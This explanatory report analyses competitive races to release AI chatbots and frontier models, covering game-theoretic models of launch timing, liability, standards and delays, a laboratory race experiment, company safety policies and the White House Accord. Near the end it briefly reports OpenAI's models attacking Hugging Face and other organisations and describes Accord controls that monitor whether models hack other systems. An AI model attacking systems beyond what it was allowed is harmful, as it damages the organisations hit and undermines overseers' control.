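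How alike the two products are also matters, because chatbot makers train their models in similar ways, so a fault in one product may also be in the other. In the simplest case, either both products are safe or neither is. The table gives one company's average earnings in that case, with two examples. Both examples use a liability of 3 and weight the two periods equally. In the first, the chance of an unsafe product is 28%, tests find every fault, and a leader keeps 80% of the market. In the second, the chance is 35%, tests find 75% of faults, and a leader keeps 60%.

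| What the companies do in the first period | What one company makes | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both launch | ½[(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL] | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| Only this company launches | (1 − λ)(1 + δk) − λL | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Only the rival launches | δ(1 − λ)(1 − k) | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Both test | ½δ[(1 − λ) − λL(1 − β²)] | 0.36 | 0.095 |

In the first example, each company does better by launching, whatever its rival does. Launching brings 0.46 instead of 0.36 if the rival tests, and 0.30 instead of 0.14 if the rival launches. The result is a race to the bottom in which both launch and make 0.30 each, although they would have made 0.36 each if both had tested.

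The race happens because the leader's extra share of the second-period market is worth more than the loss it expects in the first. When tests are perfect and the products are alike, each company will launch regardless of its rival if

δ(1 − λ)(k − ½) > λL − (1 − λ).

At a risk of 28%, both companies are therefore certain to race only if a leader would keep more than 67% of the market. If it would keep between 58% and 67%, each company wants to launch only if it expects the other to. They may both test, or both rush for fear of missing out, and in either case neither would gain by switching alone. Below 58%, both test. If the two products' risks were unrelated, the threshold for a certain race would rise from 67% to 73%. Similar products make racing more attractive because, if one is safe, the other probably is too. A leader with a safe product is then more likely to face a competitor, and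 its larger share protects it from that competition.

A race requires a moderate risk as well as a strong advantage. With a leader's share of 80%, the two companies in the example are certain to race when the chance of an unsafe product is between 25% and 30%, and may race when it is between 30% and 35%. Below 25%, each would launch immediately even without a rival. Above 35%, both test because the expected liability is too high.

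The effect on other people depends on how large the harm is. Suppose an unsafe product causes harm of 6, so a liability of 3 would be exactly right for a company without a rival. Adding up everyone's gains and losses in the first example gives these totals.

| | Both launch at once | Both test first |
|---|---|---|
| The two companies' profits, after liability | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Users' gains from a safe product | 1.44 | 0.72 |
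| Harm that the liability does not cover | −0.84 | 0 |
| Total | 1.20 | 1.44 |

The race benefits users who come to no harm. If the product is safe, they get it for two periods instead of one. Both companies lose, and so do people who are harmed without compensation. If the same people use the product and bear the harm, the race leaves them slightly worse off on average, with 0.60 instead of 0.72.

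In the second example, the companies are too cautious instead. If the rival launches, a company that waits learns for free whether its own product is safe, and makes 0.26 rather than the 0.125 it would make by launching too. If the rival tests, a company that launches alone loses 0.01. Each company therefore hopes that the other will go first, so both test, and each makes 0.095, less than if both had launched.

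Whether such a standoff is bad for society depends on the harm. If the harm is 6, society would also be better off if both companies launched early (0.50) than if they waited (0.38). If it is 12, waiting would be better for society than an early launch by both (−0.54 against −1.60), and dropping the product would be better still.

Real companies learn something from each other's launches, as they did from the Bing chatbot's outbursts, but less than the second example assumes. Gemini's historically inaccurate pictures came from Google's tuning, so rivals could learn little from them about the safety of their own models.

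Choi and colleagues also study partly similar products and imperfect tests, assuming a liability equal to one period's profit. As the chance that a product is unsafe rises above one half, the first problem to appear is a race to launch. At a 55% risk, a race can occur if the leader keeps more than 61% of the market, and at 60%, only if it keeps more than 75%. At higher risks, the usual problem is that each company waits for the other, and above about 73%, neither would launch in the first period even if they could coordinate. These thresholds exclude races driven only by fear of missing out, which can happen in many more cases.

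### How the race can consume the prize

The two companies in the first example could choose between only two dates. If they could choose any date, each could move its launch slightly ahead of the other's, and the resulting race could eliminate the advantage of being first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analyzed this for two firms deciding when to adopt an invention.

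Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, explain how competition to be first can remove the advantage of being first. An invention gets cheaper to adopt over time, but the first firm to adopt it has the market to itself for a while. Suppose one of two firms plans to go first on the date that suits it best, and would earn more than its rival. The rival could then do better by adopting a moment earlier, so the first firm would move its own date earlier still, and so on. This stops only when adoption is so early and expensive that the leader earns no more than the follower. The leader still gets its period alone in the market, but the extra cost of adopting early offsets that advantage.

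Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies the idea to AI models, in a preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete." A model improves quickly at first and then more slowly, and a company's profit is proportional to the quality of the model on the day it launches. Waiting makes the model better but delays the income. If a lone company launches at time t, its profit is

e^(−rt) × (1 − e^(−γt)),

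where γ is the rate of improvement and r is the discount rate, which measures how much the company minds waiting. With γ = 1 and r = 0.1, the best date is about 2.4 periods after development begins. The model has then reached 91% of its possible quality, and the company makes 0.715.

Suppose there is a rival, and the company that launches first permanently gets 60% of the market. If both planned to launch at around 2.4, the one that went just ahead would earn 0.43 and the other 0.29. Each would therefore try to launch before the other, until the first launch came at about 0.72, when the leader's model has reached only 51% of its possible quality. The leader then earns 0.286, the same as a follower that waits until 2.4 and sells a much better model to the remaining 40% of the market.

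Because they race, the two companies together earn 80% of what a lone company would have made. The same equations, applied to other shares, show that a stronger first-mover advantage makes the loss larger.

| Leader's share of the market | Leader launches at | Quality of its model then | Each company earns | Both together, compared with a lone company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.05 | 65% | 0.32 | 90% |
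| 60% | 0.72 | 51% | 0.29 | 80% |
| 70% | 0.38 | 32% | 0.21 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.08 | 8% | 0.07 | 20% |

If two companies both know that the first to launch will get 90% of a market, competing to be first may leave them earning almost nothing. Launching first is valuable to a company whose rivals are far behind or don't see it coming. OpenAI may have been in that position in November 2022, when Google had a chatbot but was holding it back.

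The public does badly too. Qi assumes that better models are safer and, in the worked example, that the harm from a launch is the square of the model's shortfall in quality. On these assumptions, a launch at 0.72 does nearly 30 times as much harm as one at 2.4.

The preprint mistakenly states that both companies launch together at the early date, but in its own equations the follower waits until 2.4. If both launched at 0.72 and split the market, each would earn only 0.24, so either would do better by waiting. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler likewise report that the two firms in Fudenberg and Tirole's race adopt at different times. The mistake also makes Qi's estimate of the damage too high. With a leader's share of 70%, society's total is about −0.59 if both launch early, but roughly zero if one follows later. Both figures are far below the 0.7 that society could get from the best date.

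Launches can bunch together when there are more than two companies. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that if coming second is much better than coming third, the race for second place starts early. The first company then gets so little time alone on the market that it has no reason to launch earlier, and the first two launch together. Qi cites the releases of GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 between 12 and 24 November 2025 as evidence of a race. Those releases are consistent with a race among several companies, but not with the two-company race in Qi's preprint.

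Qi's claim that more competitors always mean an earlier first launch is less certain. If a third company joined the example and the two followers split their 40% equally, the leader would launch at about 0.28 instead of 0.72. But that calculation leaves out the race for second place, which makes going first less rewarding.

### When the later company earns more

Qi fixes the leader's market share in advance, which assumes more loyalty than most customers have. A leader that launched a model at 51% quality keeps 60% of the market even when a follower's model reaches 91%, and the follower gets the other 40%.

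In *Better Late Than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) let profits depend on how far apart two companies' products are in quality. They find two possible results. One is a race to be first. In the other, one company enters early with a basic product while the second keeps developing and later sells a better one, earning more over the whole period. The early company doesn't have to rush, because its rival doesn't want to launch first, so it launches on the date that suits it best and loses no profit to a race.

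In the main example, the result depends on the customers. If they differ enough in how much they will pay for quality, the two companies can serve different groups without much of a price war. If customers want much the same thing, or the first product locks them in, the companies race.

The AI market has both kinds of customer. Many people are content with a free chatbot, while a company that uses AI to write software will pay far more for a better model. Anthropic released its chatbot months after its rivals and by 2026 was earning more than OpenAI, mostly from businesses, which looks more like the second result than the first. The comparison is loose because each firm in the 1993 model launches one product and never improves it, whereas OpenAI kept releasing better models after ChatGPT.

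### Making companies pay for harm

Liability of the right size makes a lone company choose as society would, but it doesn't stop a race. In the two-company example, the liability of 3 was the right size for a harm of 6, yet both companies launched too early. A liability above about 4.1 would have made both test, but it would also make a lone company too cautious. With perfect tests, that company would delay products with a risk of 20% to 25%, even though society would want them at once.

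In practice the liability is more likely to be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, come late or are hard to trace. If courts can connect only one harm in four to the product that caused it, a company that pays full damages in every case it loses still pays for only a quarter of the harm. The families suing OpenAI face this difficulty because they have to show what ChatGPT contributed to each death.

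A large enough disaster could also leave no one able to collect damages. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals that could deploy a dangerously powerful AI (see also *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026, for another model of such a race). In this model, the rivals always deploy too soon, and a liability of twice the harm would prevent the worst of the race. Courts could hardly enforce that liability after an existential catastrophe. The paper argues that the threat would still deter companies beforehand, but a company that expects never to pay has little reason to fear it.

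With a tax on release, no one has to prove harm in court, but a regulator would have to estimate the harm in advance. Qi finds that a tax equal to the expected harm would move the racing date from 0.38 to 0.78, with a leader's share of 70%, and close 54% of the gap between the race and the best outcome for society. The rest of the gap comes from the race itself, which the tax would not end.

Governments could instead make it less valuable to be first. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which give customers a cheap alternative to the leader. They also suggest giving university researchers more computing power and data, so that models become less alike. Rules that let people take a chatbot's memory with them when they switch would have a similar effect. Qi is less sure about open models, because a leader that expects a free competitor soon may hurry to earn what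 it can first.

### Minimum standards and fixed delays

A minimum standard forbids a company from launching until its model is good enough. In Qi's example, the best launch date for society is about 2.64, when a model reaches 93% of its possible quality. If the law required that level of both companies, neither could gain by going early. Both would launch at 2.64 and earn 0.36 each, compared with 0.29 in the race. According to Qi, even a weaker standard would help, as long as it made the companies launch later than they would in the race.

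Two companies could in principle also promise each other to wait until 2.4, and each would again make about 0.36. But a company that broke the promise and launched just before its rival would make 0.43, so there would need to be a penalty for breaking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures and that there is limited evidence of how well these work in the long run.

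Qi's case for standards assumes that better models are safer. That is plausible for invented facts or clumsy refusals, which more training tends to reduce, but wrong for a skill such as hacking, where Mythos Preview was more dangerous because it was better. A useful standard would have to measure safety separately from ability, and a regulator could enforce it only as well as the tests allow. In Choi and colleagues' example, if tests find fewer than half of the faults, waiting for the tests isn't worthwhile even for society, as long as the company can withdraw a bad product quickly.

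Theoretical models also give different answers on whether a standard that is too weak can do harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies a company that supplies AI to other firms and finds no such harm. An earlier model gave the opposite result, which the paper attributes to that model's simpler treatment of costs and of competition between the firms that buy the AI.

Qi compares minimum standards to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for dangerous behaviour. European officials have struggled to write precise technical standards, and a company can launch first in countries without the rule. Choi and colleagues add that the European Commission has proposed delaying parts of the act until 2027, but they still think such direct rules may be necessary, because fear of missing out can start a race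 that governments have few other ways to stop.

A fixed delay is simpler to write into law. A company would have to wait a set time between announcing that its model is ready and releasing it. Qi argues that this would make things worse. The argument assumes that development stops at the announcement, just as a drug company can't change a drug's formula after submitting it for approval. Companies would then race to announce less finished models, and the public would get a worse product on the same day as before.

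Qi's own equations don't support that conclusion. The delay reduces the value of leading and the value of following by the same proportion, so the companies announce on the date they would have launched without the rule. In the example, a leader with a 60% share would announce at 0.72 and release the same half-finished model after the wait, so the delay would only postpone the benefit and the harm.

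Qi accepts that a delay is more likely to help if the company can keep working on the model during the wait. Even then, companies could cancel out a short delay by announcing earlier, unless someone checked that the model was ready.

In the models, only the developer uses the waiting time, but other people can use it too. Landolt and colleagues review research on disclosing software flaws, which finds that it is best to make a flaw public after a finite delay, because a deadline pushes the software's maker to patch it sooner. A compulsory wait before an AI release could work in a similar way if it gave outside testers access to the model, or gave defenders time to fix flaws the model could exploit.

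## Does one company's early release make the others hurry?

In models of release timing, companies hurry because they fear coming second. AI safety researchers made a similar argument years before ChatGPT and also asked how hurrying affects the care a company takes.

### Why a prize for finishing first erodes care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI works safely, so a winner with a care level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

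The teams' choices depend on how much each one minds another team's success, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. It ranges from 0, where a team is happy for anyone to succeed, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would lose most of its business if a rival succeeded first is near the upper end.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team trims its care s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, the range of possible skill. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity. But with n equal teams it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races the extra risk is a pure loss. The gain and the loss balance when

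s = µ / (e × n),

and care stays at 1 if the formula gives more than that. Teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them or when they mind losing more. They are more careful when skill matters a great deal and cutting corners gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas to a case where the range of skill is 2, which is twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

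| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The percentages are the chance of a disaster. Knowing how far along rivals are makes the race more dangerous here, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions until the rival has no reason to compete. A public release shows rivals how far a company has got, as ChatGPT's release showed Google. But the model assumes a single finish line and that only the winner can cause harm, whereas chatbot companies release product after product, and any company can do damage.

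Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied the argument to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They reasoned that careful development takes time and money, so a company loses most by it when being first is worth a lot. A company that spends less on safety gains ground on the others, which gives them a reason to spend less too. The companies may all end up in about the same position as before, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if they cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

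Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive in older industries, and they thought these pressures were weaker in AI. They listed five conditions that help rivals cooperate:

- high trust between them
- a large gain that all of them share if they cooperate
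- a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a small gain for a company that cheats
- a large loss that all of them share if everyone cheats

Askell and colleagues also warned that their starting assumption of a first-mover advantage might be wrong, since some studies find that latecomers' advantages often outweigh the pioneer's. If the first-mover advantage in AI is weak, companies gain less from speed and a race to the bottom is less likely. They therefore described their paper as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios."

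ChatGPT's shrinking share of visits and Anthropic's later revenue suggest that the advantage of releasing first is real but limited, which should make a race milder than the theory's worst case. But executives set launch dates based on what they believe at the time. Sam Schillace of Microsoft believed that the first company with a product wins, and that belief could help start a race even if it was mistaken.

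### What forecasters expected GPT-4 to do

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google cut short its own reviews, the clearest case of one company's release hurrying another. When OpenAI released GPT-4 the following March, it wrote in the model's system card that it worried about a race that would lower safety standards, spread bad practices and speed up AI development. It had recruited expert forecasters to predict how the timing and publicity of the release would affect that risk.

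The forecasters expected that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce racing, as would publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, pointing to the safety work it had already done. That work took six months according to some copies of the system card and eight according to others.

The forecast is modest evidence. OpenAI published no figures for how much racing the delay would have prevented, and it called its forecasting method experimental. The prediction can't be checked, because nobody knows what Google would have done if GPT-4 had come out in September 2023. By March 2023, Google had already announced Bard and Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing, so a delay might have come too late to reduce racing.

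OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that quiet publicity also has limits. It released ChatGPT with little promotion, but people told each other about it, and it still set off Google's "code red."

### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022, an early version of Claude, but decided not to release it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later said he feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to make such systems safe. He has said the decision was commercially very costly and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. In 2024 he told Time magazine that he suspected the decision was right, though not clear-cut.

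Amodei's estimate of the cost is plausible, since Claude still had only a small share of visits to chatbot websites three years later. But Anthropic was a small company in 2022 and might have struggled to find enough computing power for a hundred million users. Some of the loss was temporary, because Anthropic later did well with businesses.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discussed Anthropic's delay in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The report counted the delay as a costly signal, meaning a statement or action that hurts the sender if they don't follow through, because Anthropic lost future sales by waiting. Any company can say that it cares about safety, so rivals have more reason to believe one that gives up revenue. The report contrasted the delay with the corner-cutting that seemed to follow ChatGPT. Toner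 sat on OpenAI's board when the report came out, so she was criticising a company that she helped to oversee.

Anthropic did not announce in 2022 that it was holding back a chatbot, so its rivals had no example of restraint to follow. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's staff had instead heard a rumour in autumn 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. In November 2022, OpenAI's leaders told employees to launch one within weeks.

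If the rumour of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot hastened ChatGPT's launch, that chatbot helped to start the race Amodei wanted to avoid. The evidence for this is thin, because OpenAI had other reasons to launch, such as learning from users. There is also no sign that Anthropic's decision to wait made any other company wait longer. At most, it delayed the first popular public chatbot by a few months.

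Google was holding back a chatbot at the same time. This resembles the case in the two-company model of release timing where each company tests for as long as it expects the other to. OpenAI's staff had reason to think a rival was about to release a chatbot, and once OpenAI launched, Google had little reason to keep waiting.

### A race in the laboratory

Historical launches happen only once, so *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used a simplified race that many people could play. Participants recruited online were matched in 172 pairs, and each played a company developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending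 each round, for an average of nine rounds.

Players also earned points in each round, depending on both choices.

| Player's move | Points if the rival plays Safe | Points if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. A player who won or tied could still have a setback and lose everything they had earned. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

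Two players who always chose Safe would average 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they would still tie, each averaging 61 points with a maximum risk of 10%, 27 with 60% and 7 with 90%. At the two higher risks, both therefore do much better if both play Safe. But a player can win the whole prize in a nine-round race with one Unsafe move if the rival always plays Safe. With a maximum risk of 60%, that move would earn the player about 103 points on average and leave the rival with less than 9.

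Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results. The data did not support the predictions. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. A separate test of each player's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

In a further exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, the rival's last move was the most consistent predictor of a player's choice. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. People who began with an Unsafe move also tended to play Unsafe more often later.

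The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048, threshold 0.05) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead seemed, if anything, to make them more likely to choose Unsafe again.

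The rules of the game may explain some of this. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe at no risk and collect more points each round. A player could make that choice for the points alone, without any fear of losing. A real company in third place doesn't have this protection, because people can sue it over a dangerous chatbot whatever its market share.

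The experiment also had no group that played alone, so it can't show that competition itself makes people take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han add that the links between one move and the next are associations and may not be causal. The players were members of the public playing for small stakes, and they could harm only themselves. The experiment does support the narrower claim that people tend to respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, which is roughly what Google did after ChatGPT.

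### How much one company's restraint can achieve

If companies speed up when their rivals do, they might also slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, examines how far this would go. Its model covers the speed of research and has no separate choice of release date, but the companies in it face a similar choice between arriving early and arriving safely.

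In one scenario, three companies start with AI that can automate the engineering work of building AI, and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A company that gets there earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster progress leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any one company would destroy the value of all three.

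A company will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan calls this minimum the company's hurdle. For a company in a race it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of companies and r is the cost of waiting a month for the reward. The third quantity, κ, measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The first term has N in it because each company counts only its own share of the danger, a third if there are three.

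With Gan's numbers (r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 1/2), the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the same pace for all three companies, speed would no longer help any of them win the prize, and each company's danger would count in full. The hurdle would fall to 0.25% a month, and the companies would accept far more delay.

| | Computing spent on more capable models | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
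|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the common rule's pace, two keep racing | 35% at each of the two rivals | Not given | 57% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one company holds back on its own, the risk falls only 27% as much as it does under the common rule. The company removes almost all of its own third of the danger, which by Gan's equations would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 61%. The rivals' response lowers it by only four more points. They slow a little because each now has a better chance of winning, and so more to lose in a catastrophe, but they are still competing with each other.

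Gan finds that the rivals would instead respond to a little restraint by speeding up if the prize were smaller compared with what every surviving company keeps. The baseline numbers lie exactly on the boundary between the two responses.

Several of the most striking figures are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on research, and set κ to the value that makes them do so. The model therefore isn't evidence of how fast companies really race. The 69 months and the small effect of one company's restraint are results, but both depend on the inputs.

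If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes companies choose the pace that Gan assumed. Gan notes that AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% in surveys, though they were not asked to assume a race at full speed. Someone who agrees with them can still believe that companies race, but needs a different model to estimate how much.

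Gan also considers what would happen if every company published its research findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and the companies would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real companies publish late or keep their best work private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published, so this is more an ideal than a policy a government could adopt.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

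Anthropic made a similar argument about restraint when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. The policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

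Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the company's earlier promise to pause dangerous AI development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy's main argument, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, is that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer study how to make it safe.

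Anthropic also blamed politics. According to Firstpost, it complained that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, while talk of safety had made little progress at the US federal level. When Anthropic wrote the first version, it could reasonably hope that laws would soon hold its rivals to similar rules.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with rules for outside review, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A member of Anthropic's board defended the change as a move to more flexible responses, instead of the company binding itself in advance. But the old promise was valuable because it bound the company. One of the costly signals CSET describes is "tying hands," a public commitment that hurts the sender if it backs out, and a flexible policy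 loses much of that effect.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that it was giving up on hard barriers to releasing models and would rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself. He also gave the company credit for saying so openly, since he thought it better to break a commitment officially than to break it silently later. The change affects more than Anthropic because, according to GovAI, policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

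Gan's results support half of Anthropic's reasoning. A company that pauses alone achieves much less than a rule for all, but in the baseline its pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. For a lone pause to make the world less safe, as Anthropic says it could, rivals would have to speed up in response, or the safety research lost to the pause would have to be worth more to everyone than the danger the pause removed. The model can't rule out the second possibility, because it fixes each company's safety effort in advance and doesn't let companies learn from one another's. But a company that wants to keep selling its models has an interest in believing that its research is worth that much.

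Six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale. A company can evidently hold back a model without a rule that forces it to. It is less clear whether a company would do so if it had enough computing power to serve all its customers and a rival was about to launch.

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

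There is a reasonable case for such a clause, because a careful company that withholds a dangerous ability protects few people if a careless company already offers it, and may lose customers to that company. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the clause's conditions applied. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the industry, took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure, not safety, governed OpenAI's decisions.

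Promises of this kind resemble a strategy in the computer simulations that Fernández Domingos and Han ran alongside their experiment. A "conditionally safe" player starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. This strategy did best when the maximum risk was 90%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy, and at 10% it was always to play Unsafe. Conditional care can therefore last if everyone starts carefully and expects heavy losses from a failure, but one careless release is enough to end it. The courts have not yet made AI companies pay heavily for failures.

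### Calls for a slower pace

Amodei went further on 12 September 2026, when he asked the whole industry to slow down in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Shortly before, Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, had resigned, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control" (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also pointed to the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face.

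When a 2023 letter called for a pause, Amodei saw little sense in slowing down, because he considered the models of that time too weak to do serious harm by themselves. He has since argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time to make models safer. Anthropic would start by giving outside evaluators desks, badges, laptops and much the same access as its own risk staff, according to International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Amodei thought that going beyond Anthropic's own steps would require coordination across the industry.

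*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the idea to his own proposal for a standards body that would test models before release.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* explains that Amodei wanted antitrust exemptions before companies slowed down, because the law might otherwise stop competitors from agreeing to do so. Altman did not think companies needed to wait for an exemption or new laws. OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. These pauses are the best evidence against the view that no company can slow down alone, although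 OpenAI made them after its own models had attacked other organisations, when continuing would also have hurt the company.

Some people, including the investor David Sacks, doubted Amodei's motives. A slowdown that applies to every company favours the one that is ahead, and by then Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI. Musk also had a business interest, because Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres. But the companies trailing Anthropic would gain least from such a slowdown, and several of their leaders supported it anyway.

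### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after the essay, on 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on controls inside each company, audits and oversight by boards. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out its four layers:

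- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law.

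The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to such controls and audits. The agreement meets one of the conditions that Askell and colleagues thought would help rivals cooperate. When every company promises the same checks at the same time, none has to fear bearing the burden alone, provided that the others keep their word.

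Critics doubted the strength of the White House's AI safety pact. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* pointed out that companies don't have to publish their audit results. Tom Wheeler objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive," and Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert, noted that it leaves terms such as "alignment" undefined.

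In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks criticized the pact's wording. The official explained that the committee's own agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The companies signed a text saying that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The text uses "will" only in the promise to hold meetings.

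The Accord also contains nothing about pace, even though every AI developer that signed it had a leader or rival who had just been debating a slowdown. Marcus noticed this at once. Gan applied the race model to the Accord and concluded that it would not slow any company, because each would still gain as much as before from going faster.

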